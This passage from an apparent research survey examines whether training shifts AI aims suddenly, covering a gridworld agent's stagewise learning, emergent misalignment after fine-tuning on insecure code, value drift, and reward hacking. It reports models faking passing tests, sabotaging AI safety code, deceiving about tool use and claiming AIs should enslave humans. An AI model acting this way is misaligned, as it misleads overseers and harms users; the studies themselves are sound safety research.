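| Up or left | Moves up half the time and left half the time, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Corner, via the cheese if possible | Takes a shortest path to the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on such a path | 126 | 47 |
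| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret stayed roughly level within each phase and dropped between phases, and the LLC rose each time regret dropped. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". It matches the theory's prediction that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

In the later part of the cheese phase, the LLC declined gradually, although the policy hardly changed. The regret did not reveal this change. The team attributes the decline to SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The overall size of the weights rose steadily throughout training, with no jumps at the transitions.

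The boundaries between phases depend somewhat on how the team defined them. They counted an agent as being in a phase if the distance between its move probabilities and that phase's policy was at most 15% of the maximum possible. With a stricter cut-off of 8.5%, the typical time between the first two phases was 43% longer.

### When the corner phase disappears

Some agents never went through the corner phase. With a discount factor of 0.99 and random placement in 60% or 70% of episodes, every agent went straight from "up or left" to the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.98 and 70% random placement, only some agents skipped the corner phase. These agents had the same task and settings, so whether they went through it depended only on chance.

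The discount factor matters because it determines how much a delay reduces the reward. In the first phase, a mouse that has reached the top wall wastes half its moves pushing against it. A five-move delay reduces the reward by 14% with a discount factor of 0.97 but only 5% with 0.99, so the mouse gains less from a direct path at 0.99.

The share of random placements also matters. If the cheese is always in the corner, the agent learns to seek only the corner. If the placement is always random, the agent has no reason to prefer the corner and skips the intermediate phases.

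When the corner phase did appear, its timing was regular. The number of updates agents took to get from the first phase to the corner phase was approximately

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

where α is the share of random placements and γ is the discount factor. With α = 0.6, this gives about 740 updates for a discount factor of 0.97 and 990 for 0.98. The formula was never wrong by more than about 9%, but the team fitted it to these same runs and did not use it to predict new ones.

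### Much slower than the ideal learner

The regret gap of 0.05 in the worked example is much smaller than the gap in the experiment. A mouse in the corner phase finds randomly placed cheese only if the cheese is directly above it, directly to its left, or both above and to the left, which happens in about 29% of random placements. With 60% random placement and a discount factor of 0.98, the mouse's regret is about 0.37. According to the formula, the ideal learner would then switch after about 4,600 episodes, less than half of one update.

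The real agents took far longer. In the run that Elliott and colleagues use as their main example, the mouse had still not learned to seek the cheese after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes. Some of this difference may come from errors in the LLC estimates, and the formula leaves out terms that can matter when n is small. But the real agent needed more than 4,000 times as many episodes, so the formula can't be used to predict when an agent will change. The experiment supports only the broader prediction about the order of the policies and the rise in the LLC.

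Part of the delay probably occurs because REINFORCE can strengthen only moves that the mouse makes. If the mouse moves right once in a thousand moves, it will almost never make the three moves needed to reach cheese three cells to its right, so it will rarely get the reward that would teach it to go right. As moves to the right become more common, it finds more cheese and learns faster. This feedback would produce an S-shaped curve like the one for two circuit parts that are useful only together. The ideal learner doesn't have this problem, because it assigns some probability to policies that move right from the start.

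### Jumps that training does not make

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, found a switch that the ideal learner makes but SGD apparently does not. Their small network had to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct the inputs. It could give each input its own direction in a plane, and in the best solutions these directions formed regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the inputs, and a hexagon represents all six. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048 against 0.069) but a higher LLC (8.5 against 7).

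The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 training examples. When the team sampled from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. The formula therefore worked well for the learner it was designed to describe, in a case where the team could calculate the LLCs exactly.

They then trained the network with SGD, starting some runs near four-sided solutions and 400 others from points sampled from the posterior. The loss levelled off near the same polygons, and some runs moved from a four-sided solution to a pentagon. In each kind of transition they saw, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. But they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Some of their LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true value, but the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

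Chen and colleagues concluded that transitions in the Bayesian posterior and transitions in SGD training are not necessarily related. The posterior can shift between regions that are far apart or separated by weights with high loss, but SGD may be unable to move between them. The researchers still expect most SGD transitions to have a Bayesian counterpart. They found one for most of the kinds they saw, but their analysis was inconclusive for two.

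Carlsmith's objection to sudden scheming has a similar basis. SGD may never reach a new aim if every route to it passes through policies that earn less reward, even if the aim itself would earn more and the ideal learner would prefer it. The theory can identify aims that training might eventually favour, but it does not establish that an agent will reach them.

### A new aim or new moves?

In the corner phase, the mouse never moves right or down. It already responds to the cheese, taking a path through it when it can do so by moving only up and left. The mouse may be seeking the corner and collecting cheese on the way, or it may be seeking the cheese but not yet have learned to move right or down. On the second interpretation, the later transition is a gain in competence.

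A rare extra phase, in which mice moved in every direction but one, supports the second interpretation. For example, some mice behaved perfectly when the cheese was directly above, directly below or anywhere to the left, but never moved right. This looks more like learning one move at a time than like giving up the corner as a goal.

Langosco and colleagues use a formal criterion to judge whether a path is better explained by an agent pursuing some reward or by a fixed rule. They tested it on a small grid where they knew how each path was produced. It assigned a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to a policy that reliably went to where its target used to be, but only 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

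Such a test reveals little on an open grid, where "go to the corner" and "never move right or down" lead to much the same paths and a fixed rule fully describes the first phase. In a maze, the two can produce different paths, because reaching the corner may require moving right or down around a wall.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, such walls filled about a quarter of the cells. When the team moved the cheese away from the corner, agents that had rarely seen this in training often failed to collect it. The same agents did well when the team scored them on reaching the corner instead, so they could still find their way around but were heading for the wrong place.

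The maze experiment therefore provides better evidence about the agents' goals, but the open grid is better for studying timing. Elliott and colleagues suggest a maze version of the stagewise experiment, which could provide both kinds of evidence. If a mouse that could already move in every direction started going to the cheese instead of the corner, its goal would have changed and not just its skill.

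### A change that behaviour does not reveal

Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. An agent that seeks the corner and one that seeks the cheese do equally well in these episodes, so regret can't be used to tell them apart. Even so, the LLC often spiked or its slope changed sharply when training moved from the corner phase to the cheese phase.

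This is encouraging for developers who worry about changes of aim that don't alter ordinary behaviour. But these estimates varied much more, both within runs and between them, and the team made them on agents whose phases they already knew. Each estimate also took about five hours on a graphics processor, compared with about three hours to train the whole agent on a slightly older one.

### How much it takes to give up the corner

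The free energy formula implies that an agent should abandon the corner sooner if more episodes distinguish the corner from the cheese. On the open grid with a discount factor of 0.98, the ideal learner would need about 420,000 episodes if the cheese were placed randomly in 1% of them, but only about 5,600 if it were placed randomly in half, assuming the LLCs stayed the same.

Experiments with real agents show this effect in the same direction, but the share of mazes in which the two goals must differ varies by task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that agents trained in the usual way kept seeking the corner until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a related task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, agents learned to seek the cheese once the two were apart in about 1% of mazes. Training for much longer helped only slightly in that task.

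The team got better results by using an adversary that chose mazes in which the agent's regret seemed high. An agent that seeks the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary usually made such mazes a larger part of training. In the corner task, every version of this method produced cheese-seeking agents when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese outside the corner.

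Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs through a level to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end, the agent learned to run to the end and generally ignored coins placed elsewhere. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment with coins scattered over the last 20% of each level. The trained agent collected coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. A small amount of variation seems to have changed its aim across the whole level, as we would expect if its aim in different parts of the level depended on something shared.

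The maze agents changed more unevenly. As the share of training mazes with the cheese outside the corner rose, agents could find it in more positions, but some still missed it in certain places. Langosco and colleagues saw a similar gradual improvement when they enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear. Both results compare separately trained agents, so they do not show how fast any one agent changed. But they suggest that an agent can seek the cheese in some parts of a maze and the corner in others.

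An agent's parts can also have different aims. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. An agent like this would have no single moment at which its goal changed, because its actor and critic could change at different times.

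### Refinement or replacement

Elliott and colleagues argue that a later policy in training can differ in kind from an earlier one, with a different algorithm behind it. In their account, a simpler policy can delay a better one because the simpler policy is preferred, in the Bayesian sense, for the amount of data seen so far. They contrast this with what they call the standard view, in which later policies refine and add to earlier ones, and an agent fails to reach the best policy only because the method was flawed or the run was too short.

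Their experiment does not clearly favour replacement over refinement. The change from the corner to the cheese altered the mouse's path in about 71% of random placements, and the LLC more than doubled. But the cheese-seeking policy kept what already worked, since a mouse in the corner phase takes a shortest path to any cheese above or to its left. To decide between the views, researchers would need to know whether the network reused its earlier circuits or built new ones, and they can't tell this from the policy or the LLC.

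The practical risk is similar on either view. A developer who stopped the example run at 2,000 updates would have an agent that did well when the cheese was in the corner but often failed when it was elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues suggest that simplicity could cause similar problems in language models. For example, a model that predicts which answers people prefer might learn to favour longer ones, because that is simpler than judging quality. They also suggest that gathering resources could be simpler than learning a separate policy for each of many tasks, so training might favour it even if it earned less reward. They present both as consequences of the theory and did not test them.

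The theory's proof also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds in the grid because the result of each move is certain. It can fail when luck affects the reward, for example if a grader sometimes gives a poor answer a high score.

All the transitions in the grid also led towards the aim the designers rewarded. The reward had no flaw that a more complex policy could exploit, so the experiment gives no example of an agent that started with the intended aim and then abandoned it.

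## Does fine-tuning shift a language model's values suddenly?

Fine-tuning can move a language model away from what its designers wanted. A few dozen training steps on bad code can make a helpful model give malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and some have described its onset as a phase transition.

### From bad code to bad answers

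In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every example answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of harmless questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, it claimed that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

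Two comparisons suggest that the code alone did not cause this. The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. Other teams have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and wrong advice on car maintenance.

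The effect is not universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds. All 12 became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, but this advice is much closer in subject than insecure code to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety.

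In most of these studies, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. Researchers count an answer as misaligned if its score falls below a cut-off, often 30.

### A turn in the adapter

Many of these experiments use a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that researchers train while the original model stays frozen. An adapter of rank r changes a weight matrix by

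ΔW = (α/r)BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed scale. With rank 1, A and B are single vectors. The adapter measures how far an incoming signal points along A, then adds that much of B to the output. Researchers can follow everything that such an adapter learns by tracking two vectors.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues did this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated their measurement, which tracks how sharply the path of an adapter vector turns. If v(t) is the vector after step t, the measure is the cosine of the angle between

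v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

On a straight path, the two differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. The cosine is 0 at a right-angled turn and 1 if the vector goes back the way it came. A spike therefore means that training has started to push the vector in a new direction, but the vector may not have moved far and the model's answers may not have changed.

Rao and colleagues tested whether the adapter and the answers change together. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-weight model, on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Some runs used risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, while others began and ended with safe answers. They measured behaviour by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

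Misalignment rose as soon as a model began training on risky answers. Five steps of training on safe answers (40 examples) then seemed to remove most of it, and a second round of risky training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and realigned models could become misaligned again. Part of the apparent recovery of good values was probably a change in how the model wrote.

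In the runs with a single rank-1 adapter, the path turned sharply near step 200 of the first risky phase. In the later phases it turned back and forth throughout, with no comparable spike, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Turner and colleagues had found that the adapter's transition accompanied a change in behaviour, but Rao and colleagues found no consistent link between the two.

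The evidence against a link has gaps. The behavioural scores compared with the spike come from runs with larger adapters. Also, if the second risky phase used answers of unmatched length, the model stayed aligned in that phase, so we would expect no spike. Still, the result makes the adapter's turn a doubtful sign of a change in values. The turn may have more to do with the adapter being new. One of the adapter's two vectors normally starts at zero, so training first has to find a direction for it, but in later phases it already has one.

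### How many steps the change takes

Betley and colleagues measured the timing of the behavioural change without using a judge. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion weights on either secure or insecure code and tested them every 10 steps. One measure was the log-probability the models gave to misaligned choices. It changed rapidly at first in both groups, which then separated after about 40 steps. From there it rose steadily, without a sudden jump, in the models trained on insecure code and levelled off or fell in the others.

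Fine-tuning can shift a model's internal signals within 10 steps. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion weights on sets of 1,000 examples. Every 10 steps, they measured how far each model's signals had moved along seven directions that correspond to traits such as honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. With a LoRA adapter, the shift built up over about 60 steps, so about six checkpoints fell within it. When they trained all the weights instead, the shift had levelled off by step 10, so tests every 10 steps were too infrequent to catch it in progress.

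The team also trained a monitor to predict misalignment from these signals. In 24 runs that became misaligned, the monitor first gave a warning at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test in 16, earlier in four and later in four. Measurements of the model's internals provided little advance warning, at least when taken every 10 steps, unlike those of the grokking network studied by Nanda and colleagues.

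Schreiber and Goldstein found a later and steeper onset of misalignment in some models. Their main example, DeepSeek-V3.1, has 671 billion weights. They compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. The difference in alignment stayed near zero until step 8 of about 40, then grew sharply. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. They conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping training early.

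Betley and colleagues doubt this, because in their runs the model kept getting better at the coding task after misalignment began to rise. The two teams may disagree partly because they date the start of misalignment differently. Schreiber and Goldstein count a checkpoint as safe unless its alignment is worse than that of the model trained on secure code by a statistically significant margin. An early shift can be too small to be significant and still show up in log-probabilities. The training data also matter. When the training data were medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 39% of task learning.

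Training steps are also a poor unit for comparing these studies. One step covered 128 examples for Schreiber and Goldstein but eight for Rao and colleagues. Step 8 in the first study came after about 1,000 examples and step 200 in the second after about 1,600, so the two events are closer than the step counts suggest.

Progress on the training task may be a better measure than either. In most of the cases that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the training loss, though with fluctuations. They also varied how the learning rate changed during training, but no schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same or lower loss. If this holds generally, misalignment appears about as suddenly as the model learns the narrow task.

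### What a cut-off can do to the curve

A judge's cut-off can make a steady decline look like a jump. Suppose the scores of a model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and training steadily lowers the average from 90 to 30. If answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, their share is only about 2% halfway through the decline, when the average is 60. It reaches 16% at an average of 45 and 50% at an average of 30. A graph of this share would stay nearly flat for the first half of the decline and then rise steeply.

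This happens because many answers are neither plainly fine nor plainly malicious. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a kind of further training that reduced emergent misalignment. The average reduction was 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40. About three-quarters of the larger reduction therefore came from answers scoring between 20 and 40.

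The cut-off does not create the misalignment itself. At each of five cut-offs in that study, at least 96% of the runs showed a reduction. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise found that changing the cut-off altered the rates but not the overall difference between models before and after fine-tuning. When Nghiem and colleagues had a second judge score their models, it agreed with the first on which of 36 runs ended up dangerous. But these checks concern whether a model became misaligned, not how abruptly it changed. The log-probabilities reported by Betley and colleagues are better evidence of that, and they rose steadily.

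### One persona, many behaviours

Training a model on one kind of bad answer may lead it to give many other kinds because they all share a cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal signals into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they chose the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on incorrect advice. They then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether the model's answers became misaligned.

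The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The rise in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the team's main comparison.

Their explanation fits the view that post-training selects among characters learned in pre-training. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give dangerous advice about cars, so strengthening it lowers the loss on such advice. The same character recommends crimes and talks of ruling the world, so one change in the model would alter many behaviours together.

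This account requires the persona to exist before fine-tuning, and there is some evidence that it does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions for several traits from OLMo 3 at different points in pre-training and applied them to a later, fine-tuned version of the model. For one trait, the direction began to have a reliable effect when taken at about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through the main stage of pre-training.

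The ease of reversing the change also points to a shared cause. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on secure code. About 120 examples, over 35 steps, removed almost all the measured misalignment. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, though it has nothing to do with code. Rao and colleagues' findings are a reason to check whether answer length contributed here too.

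Wang and colleagues found nine features besides the toxic persona that could make the model misaligned, several of them linked to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. If training strengthens these features at different speeds, averaging their effects will make the overall change look more gradual.

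Nghiem and colleagues found that a single axis, running towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how models shifted. But training on ordinary maths problems moved two of the four models in almost the same direction by a smaller amount, so a model can shift along this axis without becoming misaligned.

The toxic persona feature can also grow before any behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on data with different shares of bad answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. At 5%, the misalignment score was still zero, but the feature was already more active. Behaviour can therefore appear to change abruptly even when the internal change is graded. Because these were separate models, the result does not show how fast the feature grows within one training run.

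Small adapters may exaggerate the role of personas. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that, in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, broad misalignment fell almost to zero as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64. The paper proposes that a rank-1 adapter has too little room to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so it uses an existing malicious persona, while a larger adapter can learn the skill without the persona. If so, experiments with small adapters, where the change is easiest to follow, are also the most likely to produce a broad, unified shift. But Schreiber and Goldstein used rank-32 adapters and still found broad misalignment in their largest models, so the effect of rank probably depends on the model.

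*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may instead damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct and consistent. After training on harmful data, models gave less stable answers to the same question while playing the same character. On this account, the helpful assistant character partly breaks down, but a villainous one doesn't have to replace it. Breakdown and replacement could also happen together.

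### A new goal, a new character or a new style?

These results don't establish that the models acquired a new goal. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". Even after GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, about 80% of its answers were not misaligned. Misaligned answers were more common when the question required an answer formatted as Python code, as in training. We would expect a model with a new goal to pursue it regardless of the format.

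*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that some models gave power-seeking, anti-human and deceptive answers when researchers asked about their goals. The models' ratings of their own alignment also tracked how harmful their answers were. These results fit a change of character, but a model that had only learned to talk like a villain would give the same answers, so the answers are weak evidence of what a model would do if it had the chance.

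The character that emerges from fine-tuning is not always consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned. Others gave harmful answers but still identified as aligned AI systems. Only the first group fits the simple account in which a malicious character replaces the assistant.

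Much of the change is in style. In *Decomposing behavioral phase transitions in emergent misalignment* (2025), Arnold and Lörch split the total change in a model's answers into separate aspects, which they tracked as "order parameters", a physics term for quantities that mark a change of phase. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment made up only about 3% of the total change and declined last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A measure of overall change could therefore show a sharp transition that mostly concerns how the model writes. Alignment would still matter out of proportion to its 3% share, because a few malicious answers can do more harm than a large change in tone.

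### Stances in ordinary post-training

The experiments on emergent misalignment use deliberately bad data. Ordinary post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people or other models prefer.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances through both stages. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. For supervised fine-tuning, they compared WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, with Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. Averaging these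 probabilities avoids the problem of a sharp cut-off.

The team measured the size and speed of each drift. Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability enters the 95% confidence interval around its highest or lowest value.

When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Most of this change came in the first 9% of training (a drift time of 0.09), or about a quarter of the first of three passes through the data. On Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Each shift was toward the most common stance in the relevant examples, 72% of which were neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca.

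These drifts were fast, but no long plateau came before them. They look more like learning in the toy model whose parts are partly built when training starts. It is also unclear how much they reflect changes in values. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so a model trained on them may have learned a cautious way of answering rather than a more moderate view of immigration.

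The team also tried three methods of preference optimisation, which usually had less effect. PPO trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then rewards the language model for such answers and penalises it for moving far from its fine-tuned version. DPO directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, also using the fine-tuned version as a reference. SimPO does this without a reference and largely stops once the gap between the two answers is wide enough. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive stance after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with the drift time in brackets.

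| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 (0.21) | +0.07 (0.28) | +0.11 (0.28) |
| Immigration | +0.11 (0.21) | +0.02 (0.14) | +0.18 (0.28) |
| Climate change | +0.20 (0.21) | +0.01 (0.14) | +0.27 (0.42) |

Bhatia and colleagues call these drifts minimal, which fits most entries in the DPO column but not all. The 0.27 rise on climate change is larger than the rise in support on immigration that Alpaca produced.

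They attribute the generally small effect of preference training to the data. In common preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers express similar values and differ mainly in tone, length and other features of style. To test this, they created pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because it penalizes moving away from the fine-tuned version. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances considerably, if the preferences are about values and the method allows it.

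Two other comparisons suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves less for later training stages to change. In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind compared the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The finished models behaved similarly to the earlier versions on most tests of safety and alignment, though the team warned against assuming the same of other model families.

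*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each training stage, using three tests. The score after supervised fine-tuning was always at least 92% of the score after preference optimisation, which raised it in only four of nine cases. Supervised fine-tuning made every model more likely to echo a user's opinions, but less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. Both studies compare models only at the ends of stages, so they show the stage at which a disposition forms but not how quickly it forms.

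How firmly a model holds a stance depends on the kind of training that follows. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. They varied the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100%, producing 11 models that ranged from almost fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of answers brought all of them close to neutral. DPO on the same mixture left them near where they had started, and moving the most partisan models back to neutral took a clear majority of opposing answers. With some methods that included reinforcement learning, no mixture brought certain models back to neutral.

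## Does reinforcement learning bring on reward-seeking suddenly?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, while reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes itself. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach the model ways of scoring well that nobody showed it, such as tampering with the tests that check its code.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader (whatever scores or monitors its answers) and does what it believes the grader rewards. Either can occur without the other, since a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker can do honest work as long as honest work scores best.

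### What else changes when hacking starts

The clearest report of a sudden change comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pre-trained model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's training runs, choosing ones where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to pass.

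The team tested the model for other kinds of misalignment as training went on. Its misalignment scores rose sharply when it learned to hack, although training had never rewarded the behaviours being tested. When the team later asked the model to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

This timing suggests a shared cause. If sabotage had needed its own reinforcement, it would not have risen at all. The wider misalignment also seems to depend on what hacking implies about the model. Højmark and colleagues note that telling a model during training that the hack is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, partly prevents this misalignment. We would expect this result if training strengthens a character who cheats, as the persona account of emergent misalignment proposes.

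But misalignment may have risen in proportion to what the model was learning, as in many of the fine-tuning runs. It would then look just as sudden as the hacking did, so the result does not show that misalignment has its own threshold.

An appendix to OpenAI's paper on the toxic persona feature describes a related run, in which deception about tool use rose over training as the reasoning model o3-mini learned to hack its reward. This is weaker evidence of a broad change than sabotage is, because falsely claiming to have used a tool might itself raise an answer's score.

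Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose an explanation for how hacks spread. A score compresses many human aims into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same reward. A model that repeatedly exploits this may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then look for weaknesses in other evaluators. They hypothesize that models escalate from surface tricks to tampering, but do not say how many training steps each stage would take.

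### How a rare behaviour takes over

Reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common without building a new circuit. Suppose a model already knows how to cheat on a coding test but does so in only one of every 100,000 answers. Training can directly reinforce cheating only when the model tries it. If cheating scores better than honest work, each success makes the model more likely to cheat again. Geodesic calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

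Let p be the share of answers that cheat, and suppose each update multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by 1.05. While p is small, it grows exponentially.

| Update | Share of answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.13% |
| 150 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 15% |
| 250 | 66% |
| 300 | 96% |

The share of cheating answers takes about 191 updates to reach 10% and only 90 more to reach 90%. If the model had started with one cheating answer in a billion, the share would have taken about 380 updates to reach 10%, but still only 90 more to reach 90%.

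How sudden the change appears depends partly on how many answers developers check. If they read 100 answers at update 100, they have an 88% chance of seeing no cheating, but they should find about 13 cases if they sample 10,000. The logarithm of the odds of cheating rises in a straight line, so a few early measurements could be enough to estimate when cheating will become common. Developers could also write a cheating answer themselves and calculate how likely the model is to produce it.

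A real run would be less regular at the start. If each update uses 1,000 answers, a behaviour that occurs in one in 100,000 answers appears about once every 100 updates. It might appear almost immediately in one run and much later in another. At one in a billion, the first example would take about a million updates on average, so it might never appear during training. This is probably why the documents in Anthropic's experiment mattered, since a model trained on descriptions of a trick is more likely to try it.

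The same limit may apply to motives. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates. If a model never acts on a motive during training, reward cannot directly strengthen or weaken it.

The constant factor of 1.05 is also a simplification. With REINFORCE, the method that trained the mouse on the open grid, the average push towards a behaviour is proportional to how often the model tries it. If cheating always has the same advantage over honest work, its share follows

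dp/dt = kp²(1 − p)²

where k depends on the learning rate and the advantage. From a starting share of 0.1%, the wait to reach 10% is about 38 times as long as the rise from 10% to 90%. From 1%, it is less than four times as long. A small difference in how often a model cheats before reinforcement learning could therefore decide whether cheating takes over within the run.

GRPO, a method widely used for language models, weakens this effect. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. A successful answer has an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only success in a group of eight, but 1 if four of the eight succeed. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare cheat especially strongly on tasks where honest attempts nearly always fail.

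### An equation for how traits spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a general rule for how training changes a trait. A trait here is anything researchers can score in an answer, such as whether it flatters the user. Let s be an answer's score for the trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes the answer's probability. If the scores themselves stay fixed, the average level of the trait, T, changes by

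ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the update tends to raise the probability of answers with more of the trait. The trait can therefore spread even if the reward doesn't depend on it. The biologist George Price published the same equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. Soubki and colleagues compare the effect to a Soviet experiment in which foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations.

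For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, one update changes the trait's share p by p(ω − 1), where ω is the factor for answers that have it. In the cheating example, an update adds about 0.05 percentage points when the share is 1% and 1.2 points when it is 50%. The same pressure moves the trait about 25 times as fast at 50%, only because there is more of it to reinforce.

The team tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions after a user suggested one of the options. Reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the team varied how often the suggestion was right. Each run had 100 updates, and every five updates the team measured how strongly a wrong suggestion influenced the model's answers.

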